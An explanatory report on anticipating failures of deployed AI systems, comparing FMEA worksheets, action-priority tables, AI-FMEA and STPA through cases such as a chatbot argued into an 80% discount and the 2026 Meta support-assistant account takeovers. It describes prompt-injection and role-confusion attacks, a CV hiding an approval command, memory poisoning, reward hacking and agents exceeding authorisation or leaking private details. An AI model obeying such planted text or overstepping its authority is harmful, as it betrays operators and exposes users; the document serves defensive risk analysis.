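# How organisations anticipate the gaming, misuse and worst-case failure of deployed AI systems

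## What counts as a failure of a deployed AI system?

Anticipating the failures of an AI system means working out, before and while people rely on it, how it could go wrong by accident, how someone could exploit it or use it to cause harm, and how bad the result could be. Shops use such systems to answer customers, employers use them to sort applications, and software firms use them to write and run code. The methods for anticipating failures come mostly from two older fields, reliability engineering and computer security, which use some terms differently. For example, "misuse" can mean a fraudster's scheme or a tired operator trusting the system too much.

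### The system and the organisations behind it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It produces an answer one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it. An online shop that wants an assistant for its customers needs more than a language model. It writes system instructions, a fixed text that the software places before every conversation to set the assistant's task and limits. It connects the model to the returns policy and the order records, and perhaps to software tools for tracing a parcel or issuing a voucher. Employees take over when a conversation goes badly. The deployed AI system is all of these parts together, in real use. If the system takes actions through its tools as well as producing text, it is an agent.

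The whole system is the right thing to study because the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. A false sentence about refunds does no harm if an employee corrects the draft, but it costs money if the model can pay refunds itself. The harm from an attack also depends on the rest of the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who sways the model can directly use every tool connected to it.

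The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the roles of provider and deployer under the EU's AI Act. A provider develops a system, or has another body develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A shop that rents a ready-made assistant is a deployer, and the software firm that sells it is the provider. A shop that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own name is both. The company that trained the underlying model may be a third party. It rarely knows which tools the shop has connected, and the shop rarely knows how the model was trained.

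### Failure mode, cause and effect

A failure mode is one way in which a system can fail. The term comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet method that lists failure modes and ranks them for action. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines the mode as the way the failure appears to an observer. It distinguishes the mode from the cause, which is the basic reason for the failure, and from the effect, which is the failure's consequence. Effects are described at three levels: a local effect on the item itself, an effect one level up, and an end effect on the whole system.

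Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat when the policy allows 30. The failure mode is stating the wrong returns period. The cause could be an outdated policy page in the assistant's data, or the lack of any policy page, in which case the model generated a plausible number. The local effect is one wrong answer. At the next level up, the customer posts the coat back on day 50 and the warehouse refuses it. The end effect is a dispute that the shop may well lose.

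Air Canada lost a similar case. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes how the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after his flight, but the airline refused his claim. A Canadian tribunal awarded him damages for negligent misrepresentation and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

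The distinction between failure mode, cause and effect matters when someone tries to fix a failure. Replacing an old policy page removes one cause, but the failure mode remains because a model can produce the same wrong number without the page. Honouring whatever the assistant has promised changes the effect on the customer, but not the mode or the cause. The 1980 standard "does not apply to software", but these three terms carry over to software without difficulty.

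### Malfunction, gaming, misuse and attack

The same failure mode can arise whether or not anyone intends it. Four terms distinguish failures by what the person involved intends and who is harmed.

| Term | Meaning | At the shop | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A failure that nobody intended or provoked | The assistant gives an honest customer the wrong returns period | The customer, then the shop |
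| Gaming | Changing one's inputs or behaviour to get a favourable result that the operator did not mean the system to give | A customer learns that threatening to leave brings a voucher, and threatens every month | The shop, and customers who pay full price |
| Misuse | Using a system that works as built for a harmful purpose outside its intended one | A fraudster has the assistant write messages that pass for the shop's own | People outside the conversation |
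| Attack | Making a system act against its operator, its users or its own rules | A stranger plants text in a product review, and the assistant discloses someone else's order | Other customers, and the shop |

Access records seldom reveal whether someone intended harm. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones. It also notes whether each intentional failure breaks the usual technical rules of access. Seven of the 11 do not, because the attacker sends queries as any customer might or contributes data that the system later learns from. The paper's two categories have no clear place for the fraudster in the table, who intends harm but leaves the system working as built. The nearest entry is "reprogramming", which means using a model for a task its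 makers never planned. The paper lists reward hacking, where a system in training scores well in a way its designers did not want, as an unintentional failure. By the definitions above it is a malfunction, although people often say that the model "gamed" its reward.

An incident at a small British business in February 2026 is hard to fit into these categories. According to the owner's Reddit post, which Hinojosa retells, a customer spent an hour persuading the business's chatbot to create a discount and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot generated a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. The post is anonymous and gives only the owner's side, but the incident works as a test case even if some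 details are wrong.

The customer's aim makes this gaming, but the case also fits the definition of an attack, because the chatbot acted against its operator, who had given it no authority over prices. Gaming seems the better label because the customer used the channel that the shop had opened to customers, made a typical customer request, and wanted a bargain rather than control of the system. If the chatbot had offered 80% off to someone who only asked what a product cost, the failure mode would have been the same, but the case would have been a malfunction.

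The label affects who should pay. Hinojosa argues that a business should honour its chatbot's promises because a reasonable customer trusts an official channel, but grants that this customer's conduct makes the case easier to resolve. The label matters much less for the repair. Whatever the customer intended, the protection that worked was an ordering system that did not accept codes the chatbot had invented.

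Researchers who study how people work with automation have long used different categories. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define four, none of which involves an adversary. *Use* is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that monitoring lapses. *Disuse* is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. *Abuse* is the automation of a task by designers and managers without regard for the people who must work alongside the machine.

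Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe an invented case from air traffic control in which an AI system recommends a landing sequence that the controller cannot make sense of. If this happens often enough, the controller may ignore the system altogether (disuse) or follow it without understanding (misuse). They trace both outcomes to the same two possible causes: data at the edge of the system's design range, and recommendations that change with small changes in the input.

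The older scheme does not cover the bargaining customer or the planted review, but it does cover over-reliance, which the four terms in the table can miss. Over-reliance is neither a software malfunction nor a bad intention, but it is often why the employee responsible for stopping a malfunction fails to do so. It is clearer to call it over-reliance, treat it as a cause, and keep "misuse" for harmful purposes.

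### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from commands

Most attacks specific to language models exploit the fact that the model receives everything as a single run of text, including the shop's system instructions, the customer's question, a review that the software has fetched and the result of an order lookup. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older weakness in databases, by guaranteeing that what a customer types into a form never runs as a command. David C argues that language models may never have such a cure, because they don't handle instructions and data separately and only predict the next token.

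Developers use hidden tags to label each stretch of text as system instructions, user message, tool result or the model's own reasoning, and each label is supposed to carry a different authority. A tool result, for example, should inform the answer but never direct it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how these labels are represented inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each tag and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same every time, the probes could learn only the tag's effect on that activity.

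The researchers then ran the probes over a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the probes scored passages of the model's reasoning as reasoning at 85% on average. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's, so the style of the text determined the result and the label made almost no difference. The effect extends to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion about the source to 70% where they showed the most.

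This modifies David C's account a little. Models carry an internal signal of who is speaking, but an outsider can forge it by imitating the right voice. Not every attempt works. When Ye and colleagues tested an agent that summarised a web page, ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one, where the rate was 26%. But a low success rate for familiar wording is little evidence that an organisation's system will resist wording nobody has tried yet.

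A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its makers trained it, or told it, to refuse. *Prompt injection* occurs when text given to a model works as an instruction even though its author has no authority to give one. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect if the model reads it in a document, web page or tool result. The two kinds of attack overlap because an attacker can sometimes get past a refusal by imitating a more trusted source. However, a person who jailbreaks an assistant usually gets what they wanted, while the victim of an indirect injection is often a user who made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary.

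David C's own example is a second borderline case. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV containing an instruction to approve it. The candidate's aim of getting an interview resembles gaming, but the hidden line is an attack, however small the stakes, because it works as a command from somebody with no right to issue one. Padding a CV with phrases from the job advertisement is gaming, because the phrases may be poor evidence but the system still weighs them as evidence, as it is meant to. By this test, the British bargain hunter's conduct also counts as gaming, provided he or she spent the hour pleading and haggling rather than impersonating the shop.

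### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

No organisation can prepare for every odd use of its system, and the standard in the AI Act is instead whether misuse is reasonably foreseeable. The Act defines such misuse as use of a system in a way that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The 2026 amendment did not change this definition, which has the same wording in the consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

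White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not explain whether the intention that counts is the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's. The Act's preceding definition answers this by defining intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. An exaggerated advertisement can therefore widen the intended purpose and turn what looked like misuse into ordinary use. The word "reasonably" is harder to interpret because the definition gives no probability and no list of behaviours.

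The legal term is wider than misuse in the table above, because it requires no harmful aim. If the provider meant the shop's assistant for orders and returns, a customer who asks it whether a face cream is safe with her medicine is misusing it in the Act's sense, and any shop that sells face cream could foresee the question. The term also covers the haggling customer, and its wording does not exclude hostile behaviour. It does not cover misuse that nobody could expect, such as two strangers passing coded messages through the reviews that the assistant summarises.

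More failures become foreseeable as knowledge of them spreads. A small shop might once have said it could not have expected a customer to argue its chatbot into a discount, but that excuse is much weaker after the reports of early 2026. Organisations can also gain some protection against failures they have not foreseen by limiting what the system can do. For example, an assistant that cannot open other people's orders will not disclose them, whatever method someone tries.

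### A short history

Listing failures in advance grew out of American military reliability work in the 1940s. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to 1949, though he finds that published accounts disagree about both the year and the organisation that invented it. In November 2019 Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard published a comparable catalogue for machine learning. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a framework to help security analysts detect and respond to attacks on machine learning systems (Microsoft, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, 2020). It was renamed MITRE ATLAS in spring 2021, according to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. In April 2025 Microsoft published a list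 of AI agent failures, sorted by effect. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures harm users or society at large. Microsoft stressed memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets malicious instructions into what an agent stores and later recalls. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) published a second version with seven new categories, based on 12 months of adversarial testing against agents in real use, and gave the rapid spread of open-source agent software as one reason for the update.

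## How is a list of possible failures drawn up and ranked?

Catalogues such as Microsoft's record what has gone wrong in many AI systems. An organisation also needs a list of what could go wrong in its own system, ranked by which failures to address first. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) worksheet is meant to provide this ranked list. Car makers and hospitals use the method widely, and the best evidence on how well it works comes from hospitals.

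### The worksheet

A team carries out FMEA because no one person knows the whole system. For the online shop's assistant, the team might include the developer who connected the model to the order records, a customer service manager, someone who handles returns and a member of the security staff. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how hospitals use the method, and *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes the car industry's more detailed worksheet.

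1. Set the boundary, which means deciding what belongs to the system under study. If the team includes only the model, a fault in the refund software will never reach the worksheet.
2. List the functions, such as "state the returns period" or "issue a voucher". A flow chart of the process helps.
3. For each function, name the failure modes in a few words, such as "voucher exceeds limit".
4. Trace the effects and the causes of each mode. There may be several of both.
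5. Record the present safeguards, both those that prevent the cause and those that would reveal the failure.
6. Score the severity of the effect, the occurrence of the cause and the chance of detection, each from 1 to 10.
7. Choose actions, give each one an owner, and score the row again once the action is in place.

The detection scale runs the opposite way from what its name suggests: a 10 means that the organisation would almost certainly miss the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number:

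risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

If the team scores the wrong returns period 3 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 6 for detection, the product is 126 out of a possible 1,000. A worksheet can run to hundreds of rows, and the team deals with the highest products first.

Setting the boundary is hard because, as Barsalou points out, the same event can be a cause, a mode or an effect, depending on where in the chain you look. The wrong returns period is a failure mode of the assistant, but for the warehouse it is the cause of a refused parcel. Barsalou also notes that the worksheet handles failures one at a time, so it misses those that need several events together. One response to that weakness is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in a whole system.

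### The takeover of Instagram accounts

A 2026 breach at Meta shows the worksheet's uses and limits. In March the company announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. At the end of May, instructions for abusing the assistant spread on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. The attackers asked the assistant for help with an account that was not theirs and gave it their own email address, without needing an elaborate jailbreak.

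According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, the system sent the password reset link to a stranger because it did not properly check that the address supplied with the request matched the one on the account. Meta wrote that "the tool itself worked properly" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path".

Accounts differ on how long the breach lasted. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts* puts it at nearly seven weeks, slightly longer than those dates allow. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media's reporting that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. This suggests people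 knew of the flaw before 17 April but does not prove that they took over accounts earlier. The end date is also disputed. Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding links on the day it discovered the attacks, but Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relayed users' complaints of further takeovers after Meta had called the problem solved.

The other disagreement is about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that the attackers could complete this step, and Android Authority wrote that they bypassed it. Meta says a stranger could log in only if the account holder had not switched it on. The attackers who published a video of the method said the same, according to Krebs on Security, and they had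 no reason to play down their own exploit. The confusion may have arisen because, as Engadget reported, attackers could request a reset on a protected account but could not then take it over.

Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected when attackers abused its AI tool to hack Instagram accounts. That figure is closer to a maximum than a minimum, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* wrote "at least 20,225". SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that Meta counted every unprotected account whose password was reset through the tool and which an attacker had probably entered. Some of those logins may have been by the accounts' owners.

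### Four rows, before and after

The rows below show how a team in Meta's position might have filled in the worksheet before launch. The first failure mode comes from Meta's letter. The remaining entries are invented, and all the scores are illustrative.

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Present safeguard | S × O × D | Action and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reset link to the account holder | Link goes to an address not on the account | A stranger takes over the account | Software does not compare the addresses | Address check; two-factor authentication where switched on | 8 × 1 × 5 = 40 | None for now |
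| Establish who is asking | Assistant treats a stranger as the holder | A stranger can start changes to the account | Weak evidence of identity | Questions about the account | 8 × 4 × 6 = 192 | Require proof from outside the conversation; security team |
| Help a locked-out holder back in | Genuine holder gets no help | Holder loses the account for weeks | Holder no longer has the old email address | Help pages | 5 × 8 × 6 = 240 | Let an employee decide hard cases; support manager |
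| Alert staff to unusual resets | A wave of takeovers goes unnoticed | Losses continue | Nobody counts links sent to new addresses | Complaints from users | 8 × 3 × 9 = 216 | Daily count with an alarm; security operations |

The row that describes the real breach has the lowest number. Its occurrence score of 1 is reasonable if the team believes the software always checks the address, and Meta called the failure a "bug", which implies that somebody had intended such a check. With hindsight, occurrence should score 10, because there were up to 20,225 takeovers in 44 days, or up to about 460 a day, and on the scale that Shebl and colleagues' hospital teams used, a failure every three or four days scores 9. If the detection score also rises to 9, because Meta took six weeks to notice, the row's number goes from 40 to 720.

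Any team that lists "send a link" as a function should need little hindsight to think of a link going to the wrong person. Hindsight does show that the safeguard did not work on one route through the software, but a team could have found this out beforehand by requesting a reset to an unregistered address on a test account. A sensible rule is that no safeguard lowers a failure's score until somebody has tested it in the finished system.

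The system boundary matters here too, because Meta's statement that the tool worked properly may be true of the assistant alone, but the deployed AI system, which includes the software that sends the links, failed. Before relaunching the tool, Meta intends to make it check addresses against existing account information. People who have lost access to their old email address are among those most likely to need help, and a strict check could leave more of them locked out. 404 Media reported that users whose accounts had been stolen found no way to reach a human being. A worksheet that scores each row separately does not show that fixing the first row can worsen the third.

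### What is wrong with the number

The three scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores counts it as twice as bad. For example, the shop's assistant could reveal a customer's home address to a violent former partner, which the team scores 10 × 2 × 5, or quote an outdated delivery price, which the team scores 5 × 5 × 4. Both come to 100, but only because of how the team numbered the levels. If it had labelled the top severity level 12 instead of 10, the levels would be in the same order, but revealing the address would score 120 and take priority.

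Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bowles, list further oddities. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers, so 88% of the range from 1 to 1,000 is never used. No multiple of 11 can occur. The four largest values are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800, while 24 different combinations give 60. A gap between two numbers therefore means little. The effect of changing one score also depends on the other two. Raising severity, the first score, by one point takes 3 × 8 × 8 from 192 to 256, but takes 8 × 3 × 8 from 192 to only 216.

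The method was designed for machine parts, and deliberate attacks add a problem its designers did not face. The occurrence score represents a failure rate, which makes sense when the same conditions recur, as they do when pumps of a given type wear out. An attacker looks for a weak point, uses it again as soon as it works and may tell others. At Meta, the number of takeovers depended on when people discovered the flaw and how widely they shared it. The potential profit mattered too. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers claimed that the short account names they had seized could be resold for more than half a million dollars in total. A year without an incident would have been weak evidence for a low occurrence score, because the flaw could have existed all along without anyone looking for it.

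For failures caused by an attacker, it is more informative to record how hard the attack is, how many people could try it and what they would gain than to record only a score. The team may still convert those answers into a score from 1 to 10, but it can then revise the score when a fact changes, for instance when instructions for the attack appear online.

### Action-priority tables

The car industry has largely stopped ranking failures by multiplying scores. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and its German counterpart, VDA, published a handbook that replaces the risk priority number with an action priority of high, medium or low. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen and BMW among the companies that accept the handbook. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a standard for vehicle makers, introduced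 the same method, although Barsalou notes that it still allows the risk priority number as well.

The team scores each row as before, then looks up the combination of scores in a table that gives severity the most weight and detection the least. A high priority calls for an action or a written explanation of why the present safeguards are enough. A medium priority should lead to one or the other, and with a low priority the organisation can choose whether to do either. Barsalou compares two rows that both have a risk priority number of 120. The row with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 2 gets a high priority. The row with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 10 describes a problem that customers barely notice, and it gets a low priority.

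This corrects the worst ties, but it doesn't obviously save work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and compared the table with the old rule of acting on every number of 100 or more. Acting on both high and medium priorities required about as many actions as the old rule. A team would have less to do only if it ignored the medium priorities. However, simulated scores may not resemble those on real worksheets.

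Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, tried both methods on a real process. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 ways radiotherapy could go wrong. The main comparison used the highest severity score anyone gave, the lowest occurrence score and the average detection score. The traditional method, which selected the top quarter of risk priority numbers and everything with a severity of at least 8, flagged 30 failure modes. The action-priority table flagged seven, all of them among the 30.

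The paper favours the table as clearer and less sensitive to disagreement between scorers, but its own figures cast doubt on the claim about sensitivity. When the researchers used each failure mode's worst scores instead, the table selected 38 failure modes, up from seven in the main comparison, while the traditional method again selected 30. The traditional method's total is stable partly because it selects the top quarter, which is always about the same size. In the main comparison, the table also left out 16 failure modes with a severity of 8 or 9, including the machine colliding with a patient.

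A very low occurrence score can outweigh a high severity. In the table that Barsalou describes, a severity of 8 with an occurrence of 1 gives a low priority whatever the detection score. The first row of the Meta worksheet has these severity and occurrence scores, so the newer method would also have put it at the bottom.

### An FMEA for AI systems

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (September 2026), Pan, Hong and Xie adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI. Their version, AI-FMEA, sorts failures into four levels.

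| Level | What goes wrong | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | A wrong prediction, an invented source, a change in the incoming data, a broken tool connection | Validation, source checks, monitoring for changes in the data |
| 2. Operational loop | An agent picks the wrong tool, trusts outdated memory, skips a check or retries without limit | Validators, controlled memory, a way to undo actions |
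| 3. Agentic conduct | An agent's actions breach its authorisation, privacy rules or human oversight | Minimal permissions, an independent check on each action, an off switch |
| 4. Network and governance | Errors spread between agents, information gets lost in handovers, or oversight is weak | Independent verification, automatic cut-offs |

The levels can overlap, and a serious incident may involve all four. Meta's breach began with a software bug, at level 1. If the assistant is treated as an agent, the missing address check is also a level 2 failure, and the change to a stranger's account is a level 3 failure. Meta took six weeks to notice, which suggests a level 4 failure. Two teams could easily classify the case differently, so the levels are more useful as a reminder to look in four places than as a classification.

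A second table in the paper lists 12 failure modes with their causes, warning signs and safeguards. For "unsafe actions", the causes include excessive permissions, a mistaken target and no way to undo a step, and the warning signs include an attempt to use login details or delete something. The safeguards are minimal permissions, confirmation before acting, an independent gate that the agent cannot waive, and a way to reverse the action. An independent gate comparing the two email addresses would have stopped the takeovers at Meta. Other entries include hallucination, poisoned memory, failures of outside tools and agents that agree with one another too readily. The table is a starting list. It has no columns for scores or owners, and each organisation has to add the effects each failure would have in its own setting.

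In place of the risk priority number, Pan and colleagues offer a simple measure of risk:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The first term is the probability that the system breaks one of its limits. The second is the expected severity, which is the average severity when it does. Suppose the shop's assistant exceeds its voucher limit in one conversation out of 2,000, at an average cost of £40. The risk is 2p per conversation, or £2,000 a month if the shop has 100,000 conversations. This multiplication is sound because £40 is twice £20. If a team enters a severity rank from 1 to 10 instead of a sum of money or hours lost, it has the earlier problem again, because a rank of 8 need not be twice as severe as a rank of 4. The formula leaves out detection, which the paper measures separately through the time taken to notice and contain a failure. Because a few failures may be catastrophic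 while most are harmless, an average from a short trial can miss most of the risk.

Incident reports rarely contain enough information to estimate the probability of a failure. Pan and colleagues insist on recording exposure, such as the number of tasks or tool calls, because a count of failures alone does not give a rate. Meta's figure of 20,225 is only a count, since the filings do not give the number of people who used the assistant normally. Even a good measurement applies only to the system as tested, so Pan and colleagues advise testing the affected parts again when the organisation changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

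How well AI-FMEA predicts failures is still unknown. The paper's case studies cover test drives of autonomous cars, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of errors in machine perception. They illustrate statistical methods, and none compares a completed AI-FMEA with the failures that later occurred.

### Do two teams produce the same list?

The most direct test took place in two hospitals of one English health service trust. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams followed the same ground rules, used the same 10-point scales and made each decision by consensus.

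Their maps of the process agreed well. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The first team's risk priority numbers ran from 12 to 168 and the second's from 32 to 576. On the 17 shared failures, the second team's total was nearly four times the first's. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. If the trust had acted on every failure scoring 168 or above, it would have dealt with three from the first team's list and 34 from the second's.

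Membership probably explains some of the difference between the teams. The team with a laboratory manager gave laboratory analysis its own step, and the team with four pharmacists added two pharmacy reviews. Shebl could not match the teams exactly for experience, and two teams are a small sample. But real organisations usually have one team, made up of whoever is available, so the variation is realistic.

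Other hospital studies also found that people assess the same risks differently. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, staff at two centres assessed the same radiotherapy technique on the same equipment, and their top 20 lists shared six failure modes. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, individual scores for 17 of 34 failure modes differed by more than five points on at least one scale before the team met. The final scores also depend on how a team settles such differences. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared averaging the members' separate scores with agreeing on a score through discussion. The two procedures gave different scores for almost three-fifths of 30 failure modes, and discussion put nearly twice as many above the threshold for action. Rangel and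 colleagues found that their physicists still disagreed after discussion, most of all about detection.

Even consistent teams could both be wrong, so Shebl and colleagues also compared the antibiotic worksheets with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had thought of. Hospital staff report only a small fraction of errors, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often each failure happens. But it shows that two groups of experienced people can both miss an ordinary, known failure.

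Defenders of FMEA reply that the discussion is worth more than the score, and some critics agree. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, advise against using the method to rank failures by number but value mapping the process together. AIAG itself calls holding the discussion "the important point". Ashley and Armitage add that a conversation brings out the reasons for different scores, while an average hides them. If one person gives the reset link an occurrence score of 1 and another gives it 7, the useful step is to ask what the second person knows.

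The reply is convincing about the scores but not about the list, because the hospital teams had the discussion and each still missed most of the failures the other found. A better remedy is to have two groups work separately and then merge their lists, which would have given Shebl 83 failures instead of 50. Checking the merged list against incident reports, as Shebl and colleagues recommend, would have added the omitted doses.

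Listing and ranking failures takes time. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises allowing 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first analysis of a narrow topic. In a six-month hospital trial reported in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff completed eight of 19 proposed analyses and dropped seven for lack of time. An organisation that changes its AI system every few weeks cannot repeat the whole analysis each time, but it can at least review the rows that a change affects, starting with those where a low score depends on a single safeguard.

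## Which failures does a component-by-component list miss?

A team using an FMEA worksheet breaks a system into parts and considers how each function could fail. The main objection to this method is that harm can arise even when every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give an example from the coast of Washington State, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them during the crossing, even though both it and the ferry were working properly. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

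AI agents create many connections of this kind. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and notifies the colleague, as it should, but its email mentions the appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool has worked. A worksheet row for "send email" would probably cover messages that get lost or go to the wrong person, but this one reached the right person. A careful team could still add a row for private details, but the worksheet doesn't prompt them to compare what one tool reads with what another sends.

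### The four steps of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. A controller (a person, program or organisation) gives commands to something else and gets feedback about the result. Suppose the online shop now lets its assistant pay refunds without asking an employee. The shop's team would apply STPA in four steps.

1. *Losses and hazards.* The team lists what it wants to avoid losing: the shop's money, money owed to customers, and customers' privacy. It then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. One is that money goes out on an order that does not qualify. Another is that a customer who is owed money has neither a refund nor an open case.
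2. *Control diagram.* The team draws the controllers and what they control, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward ones. The returns manager sets the refund rules for the assistant, and the assistant sends the command "issue a refund" to the payment software. The assistant's feedback is the order record and the warehouse's scan of returned parcels. The manager's is a weekly total.
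3. *Unsafe control actions.* For each command, the team describes the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. *Loss scenarios.* The team works out how each unsafe command could come about.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and state that there are no others.

| How the command is unsafe | "Issue a refund" | A loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A customer has returned a coat and gets no refund | The warehouse's scan never reaches the assistant |
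| Given when it causes a hazard | The assistant refunds an order that it has already refunded | The order record updates only overnight |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The refund goes out before anyone opens the parcel | The assistant takes the courier's delivery notice as proof that the coat is inside |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Automatic refunds for a pricing error continue after the shop has corrected the price | Nobody has the job of switching them off |

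The last row applies only to commands that stay in force, so a single payment would have no entry there. The second row describes a failure like the ferry's. A customer asks for her refund in the morning and the assistant pays it. At noon she starts a new conversation to ask where the money is. The order record still shows a returned coat and no refund, so the assistant pays again. The customer is honest, the assistant has followed its rules, and the record has updated on schedule. The team can turn this scenario into a requirement, for example that the payment software must refuse a second refund on an order unless an employee approves it.

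Because STPA is a worst-case method, the team keeps an unsafe command on its list even if a safeguard already exists. In the Instagram case, an STPA team would have recorded the misdirected reset link as unsafe despite the address check, then asked how the check could fail. But STPA does not rank scenarios, so a team with hundreds of them still has to decide which to deal with first.

The fourth step is most useful for finding faults in feedback. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that lowers the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its allowance. In 2021 the program received wrong usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it didn't notify anyone that a change was pending.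 The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. The quota program had behaved as designed. Google's engineers had worked hard on how it calculated quotas but had understood less well how the usage figures reached it, and they have since found the same imbalance in other systems.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took some weeks of engineers' time and that the analyses together revealed hundreds of scenarios. They do not estimate how many would have caused an outage. Leveson and Thomas claim more broadly that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons are stronger evidence. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results from both. A team that closely examines the connections between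 components may do well with either method, but STPA makes those connections harder to overlook.

### Adapting STPA to AI

Engineers usually apply STPA to systems such as aircraft, where everyone agrees on what counts as an accident. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies it to three AI systems. The first is a linear regression model in the Netherlands that estimates premature babies' risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. The second is a program under development in Canada that learns to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas. The third is a general type of system, the text-to-image models that film-makers use for storyboards. The work produced a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

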